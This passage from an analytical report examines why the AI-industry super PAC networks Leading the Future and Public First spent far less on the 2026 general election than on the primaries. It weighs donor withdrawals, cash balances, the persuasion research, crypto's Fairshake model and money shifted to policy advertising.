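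Ten days later, Brockman wrote to the staff on Slack that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and regretted that it had become such a distraction for them. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the message more fully, including his statement that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He wrote that the couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time", which left room for a later gift.

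The staff protest continued in July, when some OpenAI employees pledged a combined total of over $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, according to Stan. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, described the workers as having sided with OpenAI's direct competitor. The pledges equalled only about 1% of the missing $25 million, but they showed publicly that some of Brockman's colleagues opposed the network he was funding.

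Brockman's decision was not public until The New York Times reported it on 30 September. By then OpenAI was backing two bills that would require independent audits of AI companies, so another gift to a network known for opposing strict rules would have been awkward. Neither Leading the Future nor a representative of the Brockmans would comment.

Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind. The Slack message supports this, because the only problem he mentioned was the effect on the company and its staff. But the payment was already more than two months late when he wrote the message, and the employees announced their gifts afterwards. His doubts about the network's spending may have caused the delay, or staff may have been complaining before the May meeting. Either way, he told staff about his decision in June, so it can't have been a response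 to the autumn campaign.

### Ron Conway's regret

Ron Conway, a technology investor and major Democratic donor, was one of Leading the Future's original backers. Hashim and Irwin reported that, around 12 October, Politico quoted Jay Carney as saying Conway regretted ever giving the group money. Carney, once Barack Obama's press secretary, is head of policy and communications at Conway's investment firm, SV Angel (Clarke 2026, *Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy*), so he was in a good position to know Conway's views.

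Losing Conway cannot have cost the network much money. The Brockmans, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz supplied $75 million of the $80.8 million that its super PACs received, so Conway and all the other donors together gave at most $5.8 million. His regret matters more as a sign that a network funded by both parties' donors can have trouble in a general election.

Conway had already cut ties with another super PAC, the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, in August 2024, after it said it would support the Republican running against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, according to *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* (Gerut, 2024). Hashim and Irwin thought Leading the Future had made the same mistake by courting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves. In September, about 100 Democratic campaign staff also signed an open letter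 urging party leaders to reject Leading the Future's money.

Donors could therefore have held down general election spending without leaving the network short of cash. In primaries, the network can help a Democrat in one district and a Republican in another without making either party lose a seat. In a contested general election, it has to help one party beat the other, and the result may affect who controls Congress. Conway left Fairshake over that kind of race. A network that wants to keep donors from both parties has good reason to stay in safe seats.

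Leading the Future mostly stayed in safe seats, but its support for Darline Graham in South Carolina is a large exception. Helping a Republican hold a contested Senate seat was likely to annoy a Democratic donor, and the network kept spending there after Politico reported Conway's regret. There is also no public evidence that any donor asked it to avoid contested races.

### How much cash was left

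The published figures for Leading the Future's cash look contradictory, partly because they cover different committees and dates.

| Published in 2026 | Source | Committees | Date of the balance | Cash on hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Axios | Main committee | 31 March | about $51M |
| 17 July | Axios | Main committee | 30 June | $31.5M |
| 16 October | Hashim and Irwin | Main committee and affiliated PACs | Probably 30 September | over $20M |
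| 29 October | The Intercept | Whole network | Latest report, to 30 September or 14 October | $34M |
| By 5 November | WIRED | Leading the Future; exact committees unclear | After the election | just over $20M |

Axios reported that the main committee had moved $20 million to its party arms, so the fall between March and June was not a loss to the network. The arms could still spend whatever remained of that money on advertising.

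The two October figures, $34 million and "over $20 million", are harder to reconcile because they are at most two weeks apart. Later spending suggests that the higher figure is more accurate for the whole network. By Hashim and Irwin's count, the network had spent $28.4 million on races by 16 October and $37.6 million by the end, a difference of about $9 million. If it had $34 million in October, that spending would have left about $25 million, which overheads could have reduced to near WIRED's figure. It would have had little more than $11 million left if it started with just over $20 million, unless new donations arrived. The lower figure may cover only the main committee, which could have sent another $10 million or so to the party arms over the summer.

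WIRED's figure is also somewhat uncertain, because committees did not have to report how much cash they had left after the election until early December. A figure published by 5 November must have been an estimate, an older balance or a number from the network itself.

Even so, all these figures are far above what the network spent on the general election, which was about $10.2 million, compared with $27.4 million on the primaries. Matching the primary figure would have taken another $17 million, and if WIRED was right, the network could have spent that and still had about $3 million left. With the Brockmans' second payment, it would have finished the election with about $45 million. The missing gift left the network with less money, but a lack of money doesn't explain why it spent so much less on the general election than on the primaries.

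### Whether the network was saving

Leading the Future may have had the money and still not wanted to spend it. If it didn't expect another $25 million to replace what it spent, it would have had to make its balance last, perhaps until the next election. Hashim and Irwin predicted in mid-October that the network would not make any big moves before the vote, and that it would regroup with its remaining donors and prepare a more partisan plan for 2028.

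Unspent money also has a political use. Leading the Future followed Fairshake's model, which Sledge described as building up a huge fund to punish opponents of the industry's preferred rules and support its allies. Legislators who know that the network has $20 million in the bank may worry about the next primary even if the network buys no advertisements.

The timing fits reasonably well. Brockman told staff about his decision in June, and the New York primary later that month was the network's last very expensive race until South Carolina. But in July the network's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, gave no hint of a shortage, telling Axios that its resources would allow it "to continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Hunt had every reason to sound confident, so his remark is only weak evidence that the network planned to keep spending.

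Leading the Future's choice of races is stronger evidence that it wasn't saving its money. A group trying to make its money last would normally cut spending on candidates who would win anyway, unless it values their goodwill. By 26 October, Leading the Future had put more than two-thirds of its general election money into safe seats. It then spent about $2.8 million more in the last eight days, when a group saving for 2028 could have stopped. That was a modest amount given the network's balance, so the prediction of no big moves was largely right.

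The network also still had rich donors. Andreessen and Horowitz had paid their full $50 million pledge, so Rivera-Rodriguez was exaggerating when he said the biggest backers were leaving. They may not have promised more, but they could easily afford to give again for 2028. Saving money probably explains part of the low total, especially after June, but it doesn't explain why so much of the money went to safe seats.

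### Public First's money

Public First had much less money in its super PACs but no visible shortage of donors. Its three super PACs together held about $2.8 million at the end of March and $2.1 million at the end of June, according to balances Axios reported. Between those dates they received over $13 million, mostly from the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and spent most of it on the New York race.

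These small balances are a poor guide to what the network could afford, because the nonprofit, Public First Action, can send the super PACs more money whenever they need it. In April, its leader, Brad Carson, told Axios that it had more than $50 million in cash. It said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic's gifts could not be used for elections, but over $60 million of the total came from other donors. Some of this money had already gone to the super PACs, and the nonprofit may have spent much of the rest on policy campaigns. No public filing shows how much remained in the autumn.

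Axios judged in July that groups focused on AI safety were "far behind industry fundraising", but it was comparing mostly the super PACs' accounts. Leading the Future's main committee held about 15 times as much as Public First's three super PACs. The gap between the two networks as a whole was probably much smaller, though nobody outside them can calculate it.

Public First kept receiving money after the primaries. Anthropic made its second gift in July, and in October the network sent $3 million to Scott Wiener's supporters. Undisclosed donors could have stopped giving without anyone noticing, but a network seriously short of money would hardly have given away that much three weeks before the election.

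But Public First accounts for more than half of the drop that Sledge measured. By 26 October, it had spent about $22 million less on the general election than on the primaries, while Leading the Future had spent $20 million less. Even if Brockman's decision and Conway's regret explained all of Leading the Future's cut, the larger cut was at Public First, whose known donors were still giving.

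## Third explanation: primaries and safe seats were the plan

The networks may never have planned a large general election campaign. An interest group that wants allies in Congress can often win them more cheaply in a primary, where fewer people vote and all the candidates belong to the same party. By November it needs only modest sums to stay on good terms with nominees who are going to win anyway. If Leading the Future and Public First reasoned this way, most of their work was done by the end of the summer, and their spending would have fallen even without public hostility or lost donors.

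### Why primaries attract outside money

A small number of votes can decide a primary. Valerie Foushee won in North Carolina by just over 1,000 votes, and Alex Bores lost in Manhattan by about 5,000. A general election for the same seat usually draws several times as many voters, so winning over a thousand of them is less likely to change the result.

Outside groups also face less competition in primaries. The two parties' main super PACs rarely spend large sums there, Axios reported, because they save their money for close general elections. Eight of the 12 biggest outside spenders in House primaries belonged to the crypto industry, the AI industry or the pro-Israel lobby. In the autumn, party committees, candidates and other groups compete for the same airtime, which tends to push up its price. Advertising spending in House and Senate races had passed $4 billion by late October, according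 to The Intercept. The two AI networks' total spending on candidates by then equaled about 1.5% of that.

Primaries can be expensive, though. Bores lost by four points, or about 5,000 votes, which implies that roughly 125,000 people voted and that the networks spent around $170 per vote. They were spending against each other, so much of their advertising probably cancelled out.

### What experiments found about persuasion

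*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) is the best-known evidence that general election voters are hard to persuade. In it, the political scientists Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field studies with nine of their own. In most of these studies, a real campaign contacted a randomly chosen group of voters and left a similar group alone, and researchers compared how the two groups voted or said they would vote. The nine new studies tested door-to-door canvassing by the organisation Working America in 2015 and 2016.

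The table gives the average effects from the earlier studies, in percentage points of vote share among the people contacted.

| Type of election and contact | Estimates | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, within two months of the vote | 29 | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General, earlier contact, measured at once | 11 | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General, earlier contact, measured later | 4 | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
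| Primary | 7 | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 23 | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 percentage points means that contact near a general election won over about one voter in 800. On the most optimistic reading of the evidence, it won over about one in 175. The nine new studies found an average effect of zero. Contacting people earlier did not help, because the early gains had faded when researchers measured them again.

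Kalla and Broockman attribute this to party labels. Near a general election, most voters know which party they prefer and have already heard the main arguments from the news, so another leaflet rarely makes them switch. Voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates in a primary or to decide on most ballot measures, so advertising can influence them more.

The figure for primaries is much less certain than the one for general elections, because it rests on only seven estimates and its interval includes zero. One of the seven, from a study in which the candidate went door to door, was an implausible 42 points. The two most precise were 1.4 points for mail and 0.4 points for recorded phone calls. The ballot measure result is firmer and supports the idea that party labels matter, but it doesn't show how many votes an advertisement can move in a primary.

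None of the estimates for primaries came from television or online advertising, which the AI networks relied on heavily. For general elections, the researchers' best guess was that such advertising also had no effect, but they had less evidence about it. They studied only the direct effect of contacting voters, so their method would miss any effect an advertisement had by changing what reporters wrote about a candidate.

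Kalla and Broockman found one important exception: campaigns sometimes changed votes in a general election when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular views and the campaign worked hard to find voters who would object to them. In a summary of the research, they reported that Working America used early experiments to find such voters in one state and gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have with ordinary targeting. This exception is of little use to Leading the Future because its biggest general election candidate, Darline Graham, was the one defending an unpopular position on data centres.

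### A worked example

Suppose a group has $600,000 to spend on one House seat, in either the primary or the general election. All the figures in this table are illustrative except the general election persuasion rate, which is the average from the experiments.

| Illustrative figures | Primary | General election |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Cost of reaching one voter | $10 | $10 |
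| Voters reached | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Share of them persuaded | 1% | 0.13% |
| Votes gained | 600 | 78 |
| Cost per vote gained | $1,000 | about $7,700 |
| Gain in vote share | 1 point | about 0.03 points |

Each extra vote costs nearly eight times as much in the general election as in the primary, and it counts for less because the electorate is five times as large. Together, these differences make the same money about 38 times as effective at changing the result of the primary.

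That number depends heavily on the assumptions. If contact persuades 0.55% of general election voters, the top of the interval, and only 0.4% of primary voters, each vote is cheaper in the general election. Money still goes three to four times as far in the primary because its electorate is smaller, so a group can be quite unsure about persuasion and still have good reason to prefer primaries. The example does ignore money spent reaching people who don't vote in the primary.

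### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future's strategists had a precedent for this approach. Early in the campaign, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) described the network's founders as drawing on the cryptocurrency industry's success in 2024. Fairshake, whose backers include the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was mainly responsible for that success.

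Fairshake's main committee raises a large fund and passes money to Protect Progress, which supports Democrats, and Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans. These two spend heavily against a few prominent opponents and put smaller sums behind many likely winners. Duong (2026), a researcher at the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, found that Fairshake and Leading the Future typically spent in the primary of whichever party was likely to win the seat. Most of the crypto groups' political ads were about other subjects.

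In 2024, Fairshake spent $131 million on 71 congressional races, by Duong's count. CNBC puts the figure at $200 million, which may include money that Fairshake raised but did not spend on candidates. Fairshake spent heavily in Ohio against Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto, and claimed credit when he lost. Legislators whom the industry had helped elect later passed a law to promote stablecoins, which are digital tokens backed by dollars (Lang and Price, 2026, *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*).

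But Fairshake also spent on contested general elections in 2024. In Senate races, it opposed Brown and supported the Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego. A network that copied Fairshake would have concentrated on primaries and safe seats while keeping a large reserve for a few important races in November.

### What support in a safe seat buys

A nominee in a safe seat hardly needs a super PAC's advertising, so the spending mostly earns the donor goodwill. The candidate learns that the network is friendly and has money to spend, which could matter if a serious challenger appears in a later primary. Members from safe seats also tend to stay in Congress long enough to gain influential committee posts.

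Matt Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the AI networks' goal might be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress". He argued that a few members who can stop regulation can be as useful as members who can pass a law. Bills are easy to stop in Congress because a committee chair can refuse to take one up, and most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to advance. In September 2026, for example, opposition from Democrats stopped the Clarity Act, the crypto industry's main bill, in the Senate.

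Sledge's argument explains only part of what Leading the Future wanted. A few allies in Congress could help the network block strict federal rules, but its main goal, preemption, required a new law, which needed a majority in Congress and probably 60 senators. The ability to block bills would have been more useful to Public First, which opposed preemption without stronger safeguards, but it was Leading the Future that spent the autumn supporting candidates in safe seats.

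Supporting likely winners also improves a network's published record. After the 2026 election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White divided nearly the same races by how competitive they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Including the easy races raised its success rate from 56% to over 90%, but about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing candidates.

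The same thing had happened in 2024. Fairshake claimed to have won 91% of its races that year. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates. White found that 27 of them had at least a 90% chance of winning and that 32 were incumbents.

A high win rate can be worth the money if legislators believe it reflects real power. Leading the Future had the same opportunity to impress them, having backed 25 primary winners by early July. But a high win rate matters less once people know that most of the races were easy, and journalists had been pointing this out about crypto's wins since the last election.

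### How crypto spent its money in 2026

Fairshake and other crypto groups are a useful comparison because they faced the same voters as Leading the Future, used the same model and shared one of its main backers. But they spent heavily on the general election. According to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026), they spent more than $40 million supporting Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, and another $24 million opposing Sherrod Brown, who won his bid to return to the Senate.

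White's breakdown of the crypto money shows about $77 million spent in primaries and $93.5 million in general elections. On those totals, Leading the Future looks far more cautious than the crypto network it copied, in large part because its main target, Bores, was on the ballot in June, while crypto's main target, Brown, was on the ballot in November. The table compares the two networks' spending with and without those races, using Leading the Future's final totals.

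| | All crypto groups | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | $77M | $27.4M |
| General election | $93.5M | $10.2M |
| Ratio of primary to general | 0.8 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Main opponent's race | Ohio Senate, general, $64M | New York 12th, primary, $8.2M |
| Ratio without that race | 2.6 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

Each side spent two to three times as much on primaries as on the general election, excluding its main opponent's race. With the same exclusion, Leading the Future spent a smaller share on primaries than crypto did. This is the best evidence that Leading the Future's drop in spending needs no special explanation. The network attacked its most prominent critic when he ran, which happened to be in a primary.

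The comparison with crypto supports this explanation less well for the choice of November races. Outside Ohio, crypto groups spent about $19 million of their $29.5 million in general election money, or nearly two-thirds, on contested races or long shots. Leading the Future spent only about a third of its general election money on contested races, and almost all of that went to support Graham. Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn in Nebraska to protect Pete Ricketts, a Republican ally on the Senate Banking Committee. It also defended Bryan Steil, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. Leading the Future had done nothing similar for Laurie Buckhout or Aaron Flint by 26 October.

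It could also have attacked new opponents, such as James Talarico, the critic of data centre tax breaks, but neither AI network spent money in the Texas Senate race. The crypto groups had more money for such risks, roughly $260 million, but they also spent about two-thirds of it, while Leading the Future's super PACs spent less than half of what they had raised on candidates.

The results suggest that caution was sensible. Fairshake lost three of its four contested general elections: Ohio, Steil's race in Wisconsin and Bill Huizenga's in Michigan. It spent $58.6 million on those three races. Lang and Price also reported that, with several races still uncalled, Fairshake had won only three of the six House races in which it spent at least $1 million.

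Crypto groups did much better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent went to winners. They still had expensive failures, including the $10.3 million they spent trying to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic Senate nomination in Illinois. Advertising may also have contributed little to some of the successes. Christian Menefee beat Al Green, a longtime congressman, in a Texas primary after crypto groups spent $6.4 million on the race, but according to Duong, many observers had expected Menefee to win.

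The gap between primaries and general elections is what the experiments would lead one to expect, but the Democratic wave could also have produced it, because crypto's largest general election sums supported Republicans. Crypto groups spent heavily against Brown in both campaigns, and Brown lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a bad one, which shows how much the national mood can matter. These results came too late to influence most of Leading the Future's decisions.

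### What the networks had said they would do

If the networks had always planned to spend little in the autumn, they gave observers a different impression. Leading the Future had promised from the start to spend on both the primaries and the general election. In April, Axios described AI super PACs as building up cash and "laying the groundwork for competitive races". In July, Axios still thought the biggest spending might be to come. Duong, who reviewed spending up to 28 July, thought the AI and crypto networks were in a position to spend "extremely heavily" in the general election.

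Most of these expectations were based on bank balances, which show how much a network can spend but not what it plans to do with the money. Leading the Future promised a "deep bench" in July, which could mean a long list of friendly legislators at least as easily as a few expensive contests.

The network did expand its list of races, from about 30 in early July to 50 by early December. It also began supporting safe candidates early. It spent on Kevin Hern's general election in Oklahoma in July, four months before the vote and before most of the summer's AI security incidents. An autumn backlash therefore does not explain why the network started spending on safe seats.

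Public First's plans are much harder to reconcile with this explanation. When Brad Carson gave CNBC the target of 50 to 60 races in July, Public First's network had entered 11, and by 22 October it had added only three. To reach even 50, it would have had to enter 36 more races in the last 12 days before the election.

Public First can't have had a large budget for the general election. On election night, White's tracker showed $112 million in general election spending by all crypto and AI super PACs. Subtracting the crypto groups' $93.5 million and Leading the Future's $10.2 million leaves about $8 million for Public First and all other AI groups. At least $2.5 million of that came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group that supported Republicans in several Senate races, and Guardrails Alliance, which opposed Buckhout. Public First therefore spent at most about $6 million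 on the general election, unless the tracker was missing a good deal of late spending.

Carson may have been counting races in which Public First would help through other groups, as it did for Scott Wiener in San Francisco. He may also have been exaggerating to impress legislators. But he gave the figure after Bores's expensive defeat, so the defeat had not yet led him to plan a smaller campaign. Unless he was exaggerating, Public First dropped or scaled back its plan between July and October.

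## Fourth explanation: the money moved elsewhere

Some of the missing money may have gone to things The Intercept didn't count. Its total covers advertising the two networks bought for or against congressional candidates. It omits gifts to other committees, advertising about policy, spending on state elections, and anything spent by other AI groups. Interest groups sometimes move money out of view. Sledge noted that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had "moved its spending underground" during the same campaign.

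This explanation works only if the networks or their donors spent more elsewhere as the networks' own advertising fell. Money from new donors with other aims would add to autumn spending, but it wouldn't explain why Leading the Future and Public First spent less.

### Gifts to other committees

The Intercept's count would not include the $3 million that Public First gave to Scott Wiener's supporters in mid-October. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that committees list independent expenditures on one schedule of their FEC reports and other payments on another.

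Adding the gift would raise Public First's general election total as of 26 October from $1.1 million to $4.1 million, and lower its ratio of primary to general election spending from 21 to 1 to about 6 to 1. But $3 million is 7% of the two networks' combined drop of $42.2 million. Hashim and Irwin called the gift "another" $3 million, so Public First had apparently given to Wiener's supporters before. Counting such gifts in the autumn but not in the spring would exaggerate the shift.

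Koltai found that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out about $52 million by early November, including $40 million to its two party arms. The remaining $12 million covered overheads, affiliated groups and outside donations, such as one to a PAC backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Even if the committee had given away all $12 million in the autumn, that would not account for the whole $17 million gap between the network's primary and general election spending.

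### Building the Future

On 31 August, Build American AI, Leading the Future's allied nonprofit, announced a new super PAC, Building the Future, to support state and federal candidates who agreed with the nonprofit about data centres and oppose those who didn't. At the launch, the nonprofit said it was concentrating on issues rather than particular races, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Six weeks later, the super PAC was advertising for Darline Graham in South Carolina. By 1 December it had spent $2.51 million, all on Graham, according to Transformer's tracker.

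Building the Future reported no donations up to 30 September, so its money probably arrived in October or later. If the money came from Build American AI, the original donors will stay hidden.

This money stayed within Leading the Future's network, and the network's final total of $37.6 million appears to include it. The two party arms account for about $35 million of that total, and Building the Future's $2.51 million makes up nearly all the rest.

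Sledge may have missed it, though. By his figures, the network had spent $34.8 million as of 26 October, almost exactly what the party arms alone had spent by the end. His figures also imply about $2.3 million for Graham. Subtracting Building the Future's share from the $4.8 million that Sataua reported for Graham leaves the same amount for American Mission, including the runoff. The simplest explanation is that Sledge counted only the party arms and grouped Graham's runoff with the general election.

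If so, some of the $2.8 million that Leading the Future seemed to add in the last eight days was earlier spending by Building the Future, including the $400,000 it had reported by mid-October. The new figure also means that White's total of nearly $4.1 million for Graham must include part of Building the Future's money, so late notices are the more likely reason that total is lower than Sataua's.

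### New groups with other donors

Guardrails Alliance began in June as a $5 million super PAC backed by technology workers and unions (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). It campaigns for strict AI rules and workers' rights. At the end of June it had less than $400,000 in cash, but by mid-October the super PAC and its nonprofit had raised $11.7 million (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

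Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million on its first general election advertising, which opposed three candidates backed by Leading the Future. Two were Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and the third was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California who faced a democratic socialist. Some Democrats objected that attacking members of their own party could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI. The group also spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, according to White. Buckhout was not one of the three announced targets, so the group's autumn total was probably about $1.8 million.

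Tomorrow Together, a Democratic super PAC, spent more. Rob Flaherty, Joe Biden's former digital strategy chief, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former communications director for Senator Bernie Sanders, launched it in September to show their party that opposing the technology industry wins votes. Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026) named the founders but no donors.

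Its $4 million House campaign attacked four Republicans for voting in May 2025 for a budget bill that contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate later removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Some of the advertisements warned that chatbots could groom children, and others mentioned job losses and "the end of the world". Flaherty called the campaign "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy". *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group moved into Senate races on 23 October, with $2.5 million against Jon Husted in Ohio and Roger Marshall in Kansas.

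Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed the other side in Kansas, where White counted up to $81,000 from it for Marshall. White also counted just over $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 for Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 for Ashley Hinson in Iowa. All four candidates lost. The group's Kansas advertisement promoted AI but warned that politicians such as Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". That message is closer to Leading the Future's than to Public First's, so some donors could have preferred this group to Leading the Future. White lists its spending separately from both networks' and names no donors.

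Leading the Future's money is unlikely to have gone to Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together, because they were attacking its candidates or its position on state laws. Some donors who favour AI regulation were also reacting against Leading the Future. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and has given to both Democrats and Republicans, told Axios that the network's early fundraising had prompted him to start making AI-related political donations. He said politicians' fear of "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" was what "motivates me to step in".

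Public First's donors want much the same rules as Guardrails Alliance, and some of them may have switched their giving to it over the summer. Outsiders can't check, because Public First Action keeps most of its donors secret.

### Advertising about policy

Build American AI had about $50 million in cash at the end of August, more than all of Leading the Future's super PACs combined had in October. It planned to spend millions defending data centres through advertising, local organising, research and public education, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) describes how data centres were already an election issue in all three states. Advertising there could help a friendly candidate without naming anyone, and so would not be included in The Intercept's count.

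The best evidence that money moved is that Leading the Future's main committee received no donations in the third quarter, just as its nonprofit ally was starting a large campaign. The committee's donors may have decided that promoting data centres was more useful, or less embarrassing, than promoting candidates.

However, Build American AI planned its policy advertising before election spending fell. Axios reported in October 2025 that the group was preparing a multimillion-dollar campaign. Its data centre campaign was also aimed partly at bills that state legislatures would consider in 2027. The super PACs cannot have supplied most of the nonprofit's $50 million, because Leading the Future's main committee had paid only $12 million to anyone other than its party arms. The nonprofit's money from other sources may account for much of the gap between the $140 million that the network said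 it had raised and the sums in its FEC reports.

Build American AI's $50 million in the bank also can't be counted as spending, because the group could have spent most of it before the election or kept most of it for 2027.

Public First Action also pays for policy campaigns. In July it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026). It had been running policy ads since February, when it advertised in Tennessee for two bills, including Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Anthropic's gifts were restricted to this kind of work, so they could never be spent on candidates.

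Public First Action may have moved some of its money elsewhere. The nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic. By Koltai's figures, it had given its three super PACs $24.3 million. Subtracting that and Anthropic's contribution leaves roughly $36 million that it could have used for elections but did not send to its own super PACs. If it spent some of this on policy campaigns after giving up Brad Carson's plan to enter 50 to 60 races, that money did move elsewhere. It may equally have spent the money before the summer, or still have it.

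The data centre industry was advertising separately. Since 2024, its main trade association, the Data Center Coalition, has set up advocacy groups, such as Virginia Connects, in eight states. Moore found that their advertisements in five states had nearly 54 million views on YouTube. This campaign began two years before super PAC spending dropped, so it can't be a response to the drop.

### State elections

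The FEC's figures cover only federal races, and some AI companies cared more about the states, where legislators were passing most of the rules on AI. WYSU reported that Meta funded super PACs in Texas and California, and joined Google in backing another that focused on California's legislature. An anonymous tracker, *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, lists under 23 February a $1.37 million gift from Meta to Forge the Future, a Texas committee.

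That was eight days before the Texas primary, so Meta was spending on state politics well before the networks cut back. Meta is also not a known donor to either network. Including its committees makes the industry's total political spending larger than the federal figures, but doesn't explain where Leading the Future's or Public First's money went.

It would be more relevant if the networks themselves had shifted money to state races. Building the Future was allowed to support state candidates from the start, but all the spending on its federal record went to Graham. Leading the Future's gift to Donalds's supporters came during the primary season. Jenkins found in August that AI groups on both sides were already trying to influence some state races, which also makes a new shift in the autumn less likely.

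### Executives' gifts and lobbying

AI executives also give to party and presidential committees. In 2025, Greg Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Donald Trump's super PAC. The Brockmans later withheld the same amount from Leading the Future, but that second payment was not due until months after the MAGA Inc. gift, so the matching sums don't show that he redirected the money.

Such gifts are hard to class as AI money. MAGA Inc. supports Trump's allies on all issues, and a donor may want goodwill on taxes, trade or government contracts as much as on AI. The committee pools its donations, so nobody can tell whose money paid for which advertisement. MAGA Inc. also supported Graham in the runoff, so Brockman's gift may have helped the same candidate that Leading the Future backed, but no total for AI groups includes it.

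When technology executives had lunch with Trump in late September, the watchdog Public Citizen added up what they, their families and their companies had given to his causes. According to Dayen, the total was $227 million, including $105 million from Elon Musk and $23 million each from Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. But the tally also covers Trump's inauguration, legal settlements and a White House ballroom. It includes gifts from before 2026, so it can't show whether giving changed between the primaries and the autumn.

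Companies lobby whether or not there is an election. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, WYSU reported. The two networks spent almost the same amount on the 2026 primaries. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic more than quadrupled its lobbying spending to $1.56 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $1.02 million. Both increases came before the networks cut their election spending.

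### Adding up the autumn

The table combines the final figures for the networks' general election advertising with other autumn spending on federal races where the amount is known. The networks' total includes a small amount spent in July and August, and Public First's share of it is a minimum.

| General election spending | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, including Building the Future | $10.2M | The network's |
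| Public First's advertising | at least $1.1M | The network's |
| Public First's gift to Wiener's supporters | $3.0M | The network's |
| Tomorrow Together | $6.5M announced | Donors not named |
| Alliance for a Better Future | about $2.1M | Donors not named |
| Guardrails Alliance | about $1.8M | Tech workers, unions and other donors |
| Total | about $24.7M | |

A fair comparison must also include the other groups' primary spending. Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back spent about $4.3 million on Alex Bores and Manny Rutinel, and Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance together spent nearly $900,000 on Bores. With the networks' $50.7 million, the primary total comes to about $55.8 million. Across all these groups, primary spending was about 2.3 times general election spending, compared with 4.5 times for the two networks' advertising alone.

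The wider count halves the ratio, mostly because it includes money from outside the two networks. It adds $13.4 million to the autumn total, of which only the $3 million for Wiener's supporters can be traced to one of the networks. Including that gift, the networks still spent 3.5 times as much on the primaries as they did in the autumn. The other $10.4 million came from separate groups, and most of it paid for attacks on Republicans or on candidates whom Leading the Future had supported.

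Tomorrow Together may have spent less than it announced. White's accounts of the Ohio and Kansas races don't mention its advertising, so White's tracker probably doesn't class it as an AI group. Public First may have spent more than $1.1 million by election day, but White's totals and the $1.2 million that Guardrails Alliance spent on its first three targets limit Public First's spending to about $4.4 million. Even at that maximum, all the groups together would have spent twice as much on the primaries as on the general election.

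Closing the gap completely would take another $31 million in the autumn. Build American AI had enough cash to spend that much on policy advertising, and Public First Action may have had enough too. But both nonprofits were already running policy campaigns during the primaries, so they would have had to spend $31 million more on them in the autumn to offset the fall in election spending. No published figures show any increase.

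Undisclosed money is a problem well beyond AI. The Brennan Center counted at least $1.9 billion from nonprofits and shell companies with secret donors in the 2024 federal elections, and that total leaves out many kinds of online spending. Both AI nonprofits will have to file tax returns for 2026, which usually become public many months after the year ends. The returns should show how much each group spent over the whole year, but not how much it spent after the primaries, and they won't include donors' names.
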